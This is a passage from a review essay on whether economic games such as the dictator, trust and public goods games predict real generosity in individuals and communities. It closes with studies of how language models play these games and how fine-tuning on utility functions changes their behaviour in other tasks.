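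With results like these, researchers have a lot of freedom in what to report. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* that a researcher who finds a correlation can easily justify it with an analogy, and one who finds none can say the game was never meant to predict that behaviour. One of the eight positive studies compared 20 students' contributions in a public goods game with how fast they registered books in a library. If researchers tend to publish the pairings of game and behaviour that correlate, the true average is below 0.14.

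### Consistency from one game to another

Random play can't fully explain the weak results in London, because people were fairly consistent across the games. Of the 24 pairs of decisions that could be compared, 16 were significantly correlated. People who gave more in the dictator game also returned more in the trust game (correlation 0.50), made higher offers in the ultimatum game (0.48) and put more into the common pot (0.36). People who accepted ultimatum offers tended to be slightly less generous elsewhere.

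We would expect this if the games measured a general tendency to be generous, but also if each person had settled on one idea of how to behave in an experiment and applied it seven times. The volunteers made all these decisions in a single session, with the same £10, the same screens and the same anonymous strangers. The requests outside the session involved the same volunteers but otherwise had little in common with the games.

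Consistency between games can mislead a developer. A developer who fits an altruism weight to each person's dictator game choices will find that it matches their public goods contributions reasonably well. But in London, neither decision was clearly related to what the same people did when somebody asked them for help a day or so later.

### Making the game resemble the request

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game predicts behavior outside the laboratory better when it more closely resembles the situation there. Their 440 participants were mainly current and former students at a university in Barcelona. They used four versions of a dictator game, each with about €5 to divide. The recipient was another participant in the first version and a medical charity in the second. In the third, participants first earned the money by typing 17 sequences of characters. In the fourth, they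 earned the money, received it in coins, and met an assistant with a donation bucket as they left the laboratory.

A few days later the participants returned for unrelated tasks and left with €15 in notes and coins. Their route passed through a square where another assistant was collecting for a similar charity. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering. The researchers scored their interest from 0 to 4 by which links they opened and whether they said they were interested.

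The table shows how each version of the game correlated with the two behaviours. The second and third donation figures are calculated from the differences the study reports.

| Version of the game | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity as recipient | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity and earned money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
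| Charity, earned money and a request in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came with earned money. Meeting the collector in person added only 0.07 to the correlation, which could be due to chance. The charity alone did not change it, although it raised the average gift from €1.38 to €2.24. People who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 when the money came from the experimenter. The source of the money also mattered a great deal in List's experiments with taking.

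Playing the games didn't seem to change what people did later. Donations in the square were similar in all three experiments and in the control groups, whose members hadn't played.

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate acts, but in the fourth version the two acts were nearly the same. Both times, an assistant with a bucket greeted a student who was carrying coins and asked the same question about a similar charity. The result shows only that a person's response to a street collector is fairly stable over a few days. The near-zero correlations with volunteering suggest that the game didn't measure generosity in general.

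The two behaviours outside the laboratory were also almost unrelated to each other. Across 366 people, donating in the square correlated 0.02 with interest in volunteering. This limits how well any general measure of generosity could predict them. Suppose the two behaviours share only a trait of generosity and depend on it equally. The correlation between them is then the square of each one's correlation with the trait, so even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate only √0.02, or 0.14, with each behaviour. The match with the meta-analysis is a coincidence, and the estimate is imprecise. With a sample of this size, the correlation between the two behaviours could be as high as 0.12, which would raise the limit to 0.35.

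The standard dictator game shares its weakness as a predictor of donations with other general measures of what people are like. Wang and Navarro-Martinez also used questionnaires to measure five broad personality traits and four aspects of empathy. None of these correlated more than 0.13 in either direction with donations, and all nine together explained 7% of the variance in donations, compared with 4% for the standard dictator game alone.

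### Correcting for noisy measurement

A single choice is a poor measure of a person's usual behaviour. Someone who normally gives may be in a hurry when the assistant approaches, or may have pressed the wrong key in the game the day before. Such random variation weakens correlations, so people's usual play and usual giving must be more closely linked than researchers observe.

How much stronger depends on the reliability of each measure, which is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing in the same people. The standard correction is:

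corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

The fourth version of the game suggests a reliability of about 0.65 for donations to a collector. If the dictator game is equally reliable, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is also 0.65. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.14 by 0.65 gives 0.22, so people's usual play would explain about 5% of the variance in their usual giving, up from 2% before the correction. The Barcelona correlation of 0.21 would become 0.32, or about 10% of the variance.

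If the reliability of both measures is lower, at 0.3, correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.47 and the share of variance explained to 22%. A defender of the games could therefore argue that the underlying link is moderately strong despite the weak results, but a critic could reply that most of that strength comes from the assumed reliability.

Averaging repeated measurements is a better test because it reduces the noise instead of estimating it. If one choice has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten has a reliability of 10 × 0.3/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 0.81. Researchers who recorded ten games and ten good deeds per person should see a correlation of about 0.47 × 0.81, or 0.38. If the reliability of one choice is 0.65, the same averaging should only raise the correlation from 0.14 to about 0.20.

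The available results favour averaging, though they don't show how much it can help. Benz and Meier averaged four semesters of donations, which may be one reason for their higher correlations, and their estimates became less precise when they used fewer semesters. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, had people play several cooperation games many times with different payoffs, and compared the totals with a wide range of behaviours, from donations to commuting. Wang and Navarro-Martinez cite this study, along with a later one of their own, as evidence that ordinary games can correlate fairly well with behaviour added up over many situations. However, Haesevoets and colleagues used self-reported behaviour, and people who like to think of themselves as cooperative may play more cooperatively and also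 remember their past behaviour as more cooperative than it was.

Neither method removes errors that a person repeats. A player who always thinks that contributing to the pot earns them money will contribute every time, so the measure will look reliable. The experiments with computer partners suggest that such players may be common.

A forecaster usually needs the observed correlation rather than the corrected one. If a charity wants to know whether a particular person will donate this afternoon, the person's mood and hurry will affect the donation too. The corrected figure matters more to a developer who wants an assistant to reflect how its user generally treats others. But the assistant would still need many recordings of that user, because the formula corrects a correlation across a group and can't be used to identify which individuals were behaving unusually that day.

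### What the games are supposed to predict

Some economists think that predicting real giving and helping is the wrong test of a game. In a 2011 reply to Levitt and List, Colin Camerer wrote that most experimental economists agree that realism and external validity are not especially important. The case for this view is good when the aim is to test a theory. A dictator game can refute the theory that people care only about final payoffs, even if the game resembles nothing outside the laboratory. Wang and Navarro-Martinez accept that plain games suit this purpose.

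In 2009, Armin Falk and James Heckman offered a different defence, arguing that further laboratory experiments can answer the questions raised by most objections to such experiments. The work on audiences, stakes and earned money supports their argument, since researchers learned how much each matters largely by varying it in the laboratory. The Barcelona experiments also support it, because they improved the game by changing it.

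Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez agree with much of this but doubt that many economists would be content to study how people play games unrelated to life outside the lab. Economists' own papers support this doubt. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla examined 52 papers from leading economics journals that used the four standard games without any field data. In 34 of them (65%), the authors named real situations that they expected the games to help explain.

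Navarro-Martinez and Pirla found 46 such situations and sorted them into 22 categories. Social and household interactions were the most common, appearing in 32% of the 34 papers, followed by political and social issues (26%), the design of pay and penalties (24%), charity (21%) and relations at work (18%). Some authors gave very specific examples, linking the dictator game to friends who split a restaurant bill equally, the trust game to people who groom themselves before meeting someone, and the public goods game to gossip.

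The researchers checked the list by having a language model read papers from a wider set of journals and by surveying members of the Economic Science Association, the main society for experimental economists. Both methods produced similar lists. The lists show what economists expect, which may be wrong, but they give future studies targets chosen in advance. A researcher who tests the dictator game against charitable giving and finds no relationship can't easily dismiss the result.

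By this standard, the three appeals for money in London were a fair test of the dictator game, since charity appeared in 28% of the dictator-game papers that named a setting. The boxes and the phone were a less fair test, because none of the 22 categories is clearly about helping a stranger with a small task. Charity didn't appear in any of the trust-game papers, which is another reason to distrust the one significant correlation in London.

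Al-Ubaydli and List raise the separate problem that a result found among people who join an experiment applies to everyone else only under further assumptions. This problem affects results from the London and Barcelona participants, who had all signed up to a university's list of volunteers, and results from players a developer recruits online.

A developer can apply the lesson from Barcelona by recording how people play a game that closely resembles the agent's task. If the agent will decide how much of its user's earnings to give to charity, a game with earned money and a real charity is much better evidence than a standard dictator game. But such a game is a narrower measure. As the game came to resemble a street collection, its correlation with volunteering fell from 0.16 to about zero, though with around 100 people per version, the drop could be due to chance.

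The cooking study went from one narrow setting, sharing onions, to another, donating money. If the researchers had asked each of the 300 players for a donation afterwards, they could have checked whether those who shared the most onions also gave the most money.

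## Whether games predict differences between communities and settings

A game that barely predicts which individuals give or help more might still predict which communities do. This matters for AI because an agent trained on a group's recorded play learns something close to the group's average, as the agents in the cooking study did.

### Why averages can succeed where individual scores fail

Suppose differences between villages account for 10% of the variation in people's gifts, and the other 90% comes from differences between neighbours, mistakes and passing moods. Suppose also that the state of each village's forest depends entirely on how generous the village is. The correlation between a single villager's gift and the state of the forest is then only √0.10, or about 0.32.

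Averaging the gifts of 25 villagers cancels out much of the individual variation. The last section's formula for averaging repeated choices gives the village average a reliability of 25 × 0.1/(1 + 24 × 0.1), or 0.74, so the average correlates at √0.74, or 0.86, with the state of the forest.

Averaging only removes errors that differ from one person to the next. If everyone in a village interprets the game in the same unusual way, recruiting more villagers makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes two examples from other anthropologists' work. Orma players in Kenya recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a local way of raising money for community projects, and Ensminger, who ran the games, suggests that this made them more comfortable and trusting. In the New Guinea highlands, where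 people compete by giving gifts, Tracer found that ultimatum game players often both made and rejected high offers.

The Orma average may be a good guide to what Orma people give at a *harambee* but a poor guide to how they treat a stranger. A community without such a custom might look less generous only because its players didn't associate the game with an occasion for giving.

### Communities whose play matches their behaviour

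The best evidence that games can measure differences between communities comes from Ethiopia. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) compares 49 groups that each manage a shared forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly because they put more effort into monitoring. The study covers far more groups than most, and its measure of success is the condition of the forest, which doesn't depend on what players report.

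The mix of people in a group predicted success, and an average can hide that mix. Two groups could contribute the same amount on average even if one consists mostly of conditional cooperators and the other of a few very generous people and many free riders. Rustagi's later work, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, adds that groups had the best forests when they had both formal rules on using the forest and cooperative values. Neither was enough alone, so a forecast based only on how a group played would be too optimistic for groups without rules.

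Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the games in 15 small-scale societies and reported the results in *Economic man in cross cultural perspective* (2005). People played more prosocially in societies that were more involved in markets and in those where cooperation brought larger rewards in everyday life. These two factors explained a substantial part of the differences between societies, but individuals' economic and demographic characteristics did not consistently explain how they played.

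This shows that how people play these games is related to how their society lives, but it doesn't show that societies with generous players are more generous outside the games. People who trade a lot may just have learned how to treat strangers when money is involved.

Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, studied helping more directly in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne about 6 km apart, one fairly affluent and the other among the most deprived 1% in England. Residents received a postal survey that promised £10 for completing it. The payment form asked whether they wanted to give any of the money away, so they may not have realised that this choice was part of the study. Residents gave away £5.55 on average in the affluent neighbourhood and £1.35 in the deprived one.

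The researchers also recorded other behaviour in both places:

| Measure | Affluent | Deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Lost letters that somebody posted | 20 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Surveys returned | 43.5% | 21.7% |
| Littering seen in 12 hours | 4 times | 25 times |
| Crime and antisocial behaviour reported in four months | 200 incidents | 385 incidents |
| Helped when a stranger dropped something | 38 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
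| Gave directions to a hospital | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Looked for change for a coin | 15 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The game results matched the first four measures, but the neighbourhoods hardly differed on the last three, all of which involved a stranger nearby. Nettle and colleagues suggest that people in the deprived neighbourhood avoid starting encounters with strangers but help once they are in one. An agent that inferred a low altruism weight from these people's £1.35 in the game would miss this distinction.

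It is also hard to say what caused the agreement, because two neighbourhoods that differ in income, health and housing will differ in many other ways. In the two neighbourhoods combined, people who reported more trust in their neighbours and closer ties with them gave more (a correlation of 0.40). Within each neighbourhood, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.13, and neither was statistically significant.

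### Communities whose play doesn't match

The best-known negative result comes from the Tsimane, who live by farming, fishing and hunting in lowland Bolivia. *Collective Action in Action* (Gurven and Winking, 2008) compared how people in two villages played the games with behaviour such as sharing food, digging a well and contributing to a feast. Two of the 20 tests were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. The samples were small, with 18 people in the comparison between gifts in the dictator game and work on the well.

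Everyday acts of cooperation were also mostly unrelated to one another. People's circumstances often seemed to matter more than their character. For instance, 14 men lived near the main river and so had little use for the well, and none of them helped dig it.

These tests compare individuals, so they don't rule out that games predict differences between communities. Gurven and Winking accept that group results have sometimes reflected local values, but they also mention that the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania both share a lot of food yet play the ultimatum game very differently. Several societies that depend on face-to-face cooperation also play more selfishly than people in industrialised countries.

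A researcher who visits one village per society can't separate the effects of the society's culture from those of the village's circumstances. Lamba and Mace (2011) therefore compared villages of a single ethnic group in India, and found considerable differences in cooperation between them. According to Nettle and colleagues, behavior in a public goods game correlated positively but only weakly, across the villages, with how people shared out salt, a valued resource there.

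Differences between villages in how people play games can have causes that few people would call values. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations*, a study of 720 people in 36 villages, links cooperation in games to how common it is for women to leave the community they were born in.

More realistic games may predict real behavior better, as they did in Barcelona. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, a 2016 study of the Agta, used games in which people shared resources with named members of their community instead of anonymous strangers, and their choices corresponded to real cooperation.

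### The same game under a local name

Cronk tested how much a group's play depends on what its members think the game is about. Maasai men in Kenya use the word *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", for a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. A partner asks only for what he needs, and the other gives that much if he can. Nobody keeps accounts, so one partner may do all the giving for years. The men Cronk interviewed distinguished *osotua* sharply from debt.

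Fifty pairs of men then played a trust game in which each player started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. For half of the pairs, the instructions included one extra sentence, "This is an osotua game."

| | No label | *Osotua* label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that senders gave | 38% | 31% |
| Share of their money that receivers returned | 33% | 26% |
| Amount senders expected back | 90 shillings | 64 shillings |

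The statistical evidence for these differences is modest. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction. Even so, the difference in what senders gave was not significant (p = 0.11). The difference was significant when he pooled the senders' and receivers' transfers (p = 0.024).

Without the label, senders who gave more expected a larger share back, whereas with it, receivers returned a larger share to senders who had given less. Cronk interprets this as a change from investing to meeting genuine needs, and warns against treating the lower transfers as a sign of lower trust.

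A learning system that follows the usual reading of the game, treating a sender's transfer as a measure of trust or altruism, would therefore wrongly infer that Maasai men care less about each other when they think of *osotua*, one of their most serious obligations. To learn what *osotua* requires, it would have to be given data on how much each partner needs, but in this game both started with the same amount.

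### From the laboratory to the fishing pond

Changing the activity can matter as much as changing the community. Stoop, whose envelope experiment was described earlier, studied with Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest where cooperation breaks down as the setting moves from the laboratory to a trout pond in the Netherlands. Their study appeared in 2012, but the figures here are from Stoop and colleagues' 2010 working paper.

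They began with a game on paper. In each of six rounds, the members of a group of four chose to catch zero, one or two imaginary fish. Each fish caught paid the player €1, while each fish left paid 50 cents to each of the other three. If everyone caught two fish, each player earned €2, and if nobody caught any, each earned €3. The researchers then moved towards real fishing in stages:

1. Thirty-two students played in a university laboratory. They cooperated at first, then less and less, as people usually do in public goods games.
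2. Thirty-two of the pond's customers played in its restaurant, which the researchers had set up as a laboratory. They cooperated more than the students.
3. Twenty-eight customers made the same decisions on paper while they were fishing. They cooperated more than the customers in the restaurant.
4. Other sessions replaced the imaginary fish with real trout. Each person could catch up to two in 40 minutes, and each fish below that limit paid €2 to each of the other three members of the group. Cooperation disappeared.

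The researchers measured cooperation in the last stage by comparing that stage with sessions in which people fished under the same limit but without the payments. People who could earn money for others by fishing less cast their lines 0.63 times a minute, compared with 0.59 times in the sessions without payments, and caught at least as many fish. Two experimenters counted every cast, so close observation didn't produce cooperation either.

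An altruism weight, w, fitted to the paper game would have predicted the opposite. Leaving an imaginary fish costs €1 and brings the others €1.50, so it is worthwhile only if w is above two thirds. Leaving a real trout brought the others €6. In a survey of the pond's customers, those who gave a price said they would pay €3.50 on average for the right to catch their first fish. At that value, leaving the trout is worthwhile if w is above about 0.58, so people who left imaginary fish out of altruism should also have left real ones.

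People who had come to fish may have been unwilling to give it up for money, so *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game* (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop, 2015) tested a version in which restraint led to more fishing. Each group started with a quota of eight fish, and whatever it left uncaught allowed the quota to grow for the next hour. A patient group could catch 20 fish in four hours, while a group that caught all eight at once had to stop. People fished just as hard when the quota was low as when it was high, and the paper reports strong support for the prediction that people would act selfishly.

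Stoop and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on the activity people have to give up. Neither the type of participant nor the location can explain the result. But real fishing differs from the paper game in more than one way. On paper, holding back takes a moment, while at the pond a person has to leave the rod idle while others keep fishing. The main comparison also involved only 11 groups with the payments and eight without, so it could have missed a small amount of cooperation.

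Fehr and Leibbrandt found that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a game used equipment that spared young animals. This seems to conflict with the Dutch result, but their study compared fishermen with one another, while the Dutch study compared average behaviour in different settings. A game could identify the more restrained fishermen and still greatly overestimate how much restraint they show on the water. The Brazilians also depended on the catch for their living.

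### Variation within and between groups

Even where groups differ clearly, most of the variation is usually among people in the same group. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure is between groups. The Newcastle gift figure is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Groups | Measure | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Latino and White players of the cooking game | Onions shared per soup | 4% |
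| Eight neighbourhoods in and around Newcastle | Trust reported in a survey | 7% |
| Nine Tsimane villages | Dictator gifts | 10% |
| Two contrasting Newcastle neighbourhoods | Dictator gifts | 20% |

The Tsimane figure comes from *Culture sometimes matters* (Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter, 2008). It is probably a little high, because dividing the same 211 or so dictators into nine groups at random would explain about 4% of the variation on average. The Newcastle researchers chose two neighbourhoods for their extreme difference in deprivation, so 20% isn't typical of an English city.

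People within a group usually differ more than groups differ from each other. Hadza camps are an exception, since contributions to a public good vary a lot between camps but little within them. Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about preferences such as altruism, trust and patience, using questions they had checked against experiments. They also found larger differences within countries than between them, though countries still differed substantially. Within countries, altruism and related preferences were correlated with prosocial behaviour, which supports using the survey to measure individuals as well as countries.

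If groups account for 10% of the variation, knowing someone's group reduces the typical error in predicting their gift by only about 5% (1 − √0.9). In the cooking game, where groups account for 4%, the reduction is about 2%. A group average can therefore help predict how much a village will raise, even though it is nearly useless for predicting what one villager will give.

### Giving an AI a culture's value

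A developer who wants one number for a culture has to decide whom to sample. In Gurven and colleagues' study of the Tsimane, dictator game players in the village of Jerusalem gave 28% on average, while those in Chacal gave 51%. The average over all nine villages was 41%, compared with 32% in earlier work with the Tsimane. An agent trained on choices from Jerusalem would behave quite differently from one trained on choices from Chacal, yet a developer could call either culturally Tsimane.

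The setting also changes how communities rank. In Cedral, private gifts averaged 47%, the third highest of the nine villages. When the researchers said they would announce everyone's gift afterwards, the village's average fell to 42%, the third lowest.

People's choices may also differ from what they think is right. Gurven and colleagues asked how much a dictator ought to give. Dictators in La Cruz and Chacal gave almost the same amount, about half, but the average answer was 33% in La Cruz and 63% in Chacal. An agent that learned only from the gifts would treat the two villages' values as the same. Differences between villages explained 21% of the variation in these answers, about twice as much as they explained for gifts, so moral opinions differed more between villages than behaviour did.

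An average may also be far from what most individuals gave. Residents of the affluent Newcastle neighbourhood gave an average of £5.55 of their £10, but only about 60% gave anything, so those who gave must have averaged roughly £9.25. Most residents therefore gave either nothing or nearly everything. An agent that gave £5.55 for each resident would match the neighbourhood's total, but give too much for some residents and too little for most of the others.

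Low giving in the deprived neighbourhood may partly reflect how much people there needed the £10. An AI agent that allocates a charity's money doesn't need the money itself, so if it copied their giving, it would treat a response to poverty as a rule about how much other people matter. It would keep following that rule even if the residents became richer.

A developer who wants an assistant to reflect its user could start with the group's average and rely on it less as the user makes more choices. With the lower of the two reliabilities assumed in the last section, the user's own record would make up 30% of the best estimate after one choice and 81% after ten, with the group average making up the rest. This method accounts for differences between people, but if the whole group interpreted the game in the same unusual way, the user's choices in that game are likely to contain the same error.

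## Whether language models carry game-trained behaviour into other tasks

The agents in the cooking study learned about helping only from recorded play. A language model already tends to play in certain ways before anyone trains it on a game, because it has been trained on a vast amount of text and usually also to be helpful. To give it a value from games, a developer has to change those tendencies and then check whether the change carries over to other tasks.

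### How models play without special training

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with 112 people from an earlier experiment. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the second player sees the first player's choice. GPT-4o cooperated as first player 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. As the payoffs changed, people's rate of cooperation ranged from 18% to 43%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%.

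*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of this kind and finds that models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Being more cooperative and being closer to equilibrium can be opposite results, since the equilibrium of a public goods game is to contribute nothing.

Small changes in wording can also change how much a model gives. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message). Most models usually split the money equally. Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from an equal split, but long system prompts borrowed from commercial chatbots made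 several others more generous. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

Reasoning before answering can have a much larger effect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, running each game 100 times.

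| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Average dictator gift | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 99% / 93% |

The table also shows that generosity in one game poorly predicts generosity in another. In the altruism-weight model, contributing to the pot in a public goods game takes less altruism than giving as a dictator. Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its money as a dictator but kept its money in most public goods games.

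Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason by splitting the decision into steps, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with fifteen steps. The wording of the steps may have contributed to the drop, because GPT-4o wrote them and the last one in a published example is an instruction to ensure self-interest. The comparison between ordinary and reasoning models doesn't have this problem.

The effect of reasoning may not hold for all models, however. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, in six group games. On a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (selfish equilibrium), reasoning models were only 0.02 closer to the selfish end, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. The interval rules out an average effect as large as the one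 in OpenAI's and Google's models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be as generous as its predecessor.

### Turning a utility function into training examples

Lu and colleagues wanted to replace GPT-4o's habits with preferences they had chosen. They wrote down two utility functions and trained one copy of the model on each. Both are versions of

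value = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the opponent played the same strategy

The "rational" agent has a κ of 0, so its utility function includes only its own expected payoff. The "moral" agent has a κ of 0.5, so it gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, an idea in the spirit of Kant's ethics. Neither function includes the opponent's payoff, so the moral agent isn't altruistic in the sense used so far.

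A program solved prisoner's dilemmas under each function and wrote out the reasoning and the answer. In one example, both players get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The rational second player always defects, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. The first player has to guess how the opponent will respond. The program assumes that 28% of opponents return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection:

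- Cooperating first is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16.
- Defecting first is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

The rational agent should therefore cooperate as first player but defect as second. Under the moral function, it should cooperate as first player and return cooperation as second. If both players do this, each gets 81. If both cooperate as first player but defect as second, they get 34 or 90 depending on their role, which averages 62. Averaging the 81 and the 62 with the expected payoffs gives about 65 for returning cooperation and 57 for exploiting it.

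Each agent learned from 400 such examples, all prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Lu and colleagues chose most of them so that the agent's right answer would differ from that of other types of player, such as a pure altruist. The right answers come from economic theory rather than from people's choices. Recorded play was used only for the assumed beliefs about opponents, which are averages from the 112 people. Lu and colleagues trained the agents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so their results show what a customer can do to GPT-4o, not how OpenAI trains it.

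### What the two agents learned

The researchers then tested both agents on six versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, with two options at every decision.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Return cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
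| Send money (trust) | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Return money (trust) | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offer an equal split (ultimatum) | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept an unequal split (ultimatum) | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents differ as they should in whether they return cooperation. Their behaviour fit their intended values less well in the other two games, which were absent from the training examples. A selfish receiver in the trust game returns nothing, but the rational agent returned money 55% of the time. A selfish responder in the ultimatum game accepts any offer worth more than refusing. The least equal offer gave the responder 15 points, compared with 10 for refusing, but the rational agent refused it every time. Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player should also accept any offer, but the moral agent accepted this one only 2% of the time.

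Lu and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini without any fine-tuning. Both models accepted every unequal offer and almost never returned money. They behaved more like the selfish player in economic theory than the agent trained to be selfish did.

To summarise the changes, the researchers fitted a formula with two more parameters. Here α measures how much a player minds having less than the opponent, and β how much the player minds having more. (The same letters had a different meaning in the Frankfurt experiments.)

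| Player | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Rational agent (target: 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent (target: 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral agent's κ came close to its target, while the rational agent's κ moved away from its target. The moral agent's β stayed far from zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when a player's beliefs about others resemble its own strategy, or that there were too few examples. They treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour and don't claim that the model contains the corresponding preferences.

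The agents' choices also conflict with their estimates of what opponents will do. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 45 each, mutual defection 15, a lone defector 90 and a lone cooperator 10. The rational agent estimated a 50% chance that an opponent would cooperate after cooperation and a 47% chance after defection. Given those estimates, the expected payoff was 27.5 for cooperating first and about 50 for defecting, yet the agent cooperated in every session. Defecting also had the higher expected payoff under the beliefs in the training examples. Lu and colleagues think this may be because the training data included many examples in which cooperating first was correct. If so, the model at least partly learned to repeat a common answer instead of calculating the best one.

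A fixed preference should also hold when the wording changes. When the researchers did not tell the rational agent what kind of decision-maker it was, it returned money in 9% of trust games, down from 55%. They describe the influence of such cues as limited, which is true for this agent in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the trust game. Instructions alone worked even less well than training. GPT-4o still reciprocated cooperation almost every time when prompted to be purely self-interested.

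### Crash dilemmas and prices

Lu and colleagues next tested the agents on two tasks unlike the training games. The first came from a 2016 study of self-driving cars by Bonnefon and colleagues. The agent was told to imagine riding in a car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians, then to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy a car that saves the most lives. The moral agent's average rating was 66 when its fellow passenger was a relative and 67 when the passenger was a coworker. The rational agent's averages were 20 and 87.5.

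Lu and colleagues interpret this gap as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But a purely selfish passenger would want a car that protects its passengers, no matter who sat beside them. The rational agent's average interest in buying such a car was 0 with a relative and 1 with a coworker, while people's was above 40 in both cases. The average of 20 is also misleading, because its standard deviation is the largest possible for that average, which means about 40 of the 200 answers were 100 and the rest were 0.

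In the second task, two copies of an agent set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive equilibrium price was 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, pairs of untrained GPT-4o agents charged 1.84 on average, rational agents 1.73 and moral agents 1.64. With a prompt that encouraged undercutting, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44.

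The moral agent's Kantian utility function predicts high prices, although Lu and colleagues describe the agent's low prices as consistent with its Kantian preferences. A seller who asks what would happen if its rival set the same price will find that high prices are more profitable, and the function doesn't include customers' interests. Solving the pricing game for two sellers with a κ of 0.5 gives a single-round equilibrium price of about 1.71, well above the competitive level. The moral agent went below that level when the prompt encouraged undercutting.

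Training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas changed behaviour in other tasks, but not reliably in the direction the utility function implies. The pricing results rest on only three runs per condition. The fine-tuned model also became better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers, which the payoffs don't explain. A developer can't work out the side effects of such training from the utility function and has to test for them.

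### Models trained to predict people

Models built to forecast behaviour rely much more on recorded human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote each session as text and scored the model only on the parts where a person had responded. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the responses of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its score on a typical response is equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama before fine-tuning.

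Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues plan to add economic games later. Centaur still predicted behaviour well in a separate test that included such games. Researchers dispute how much this reveals about the mind, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone interpreting such results needs to examine the training data closely.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) built another family of models, *Be.FM*, on a wider mixture of behavioural data. The model card for Be.FM 1.5 lists its purposes as predicting survey answers, personality scores, demographic attributes, and behaviour in economic and strategic games.

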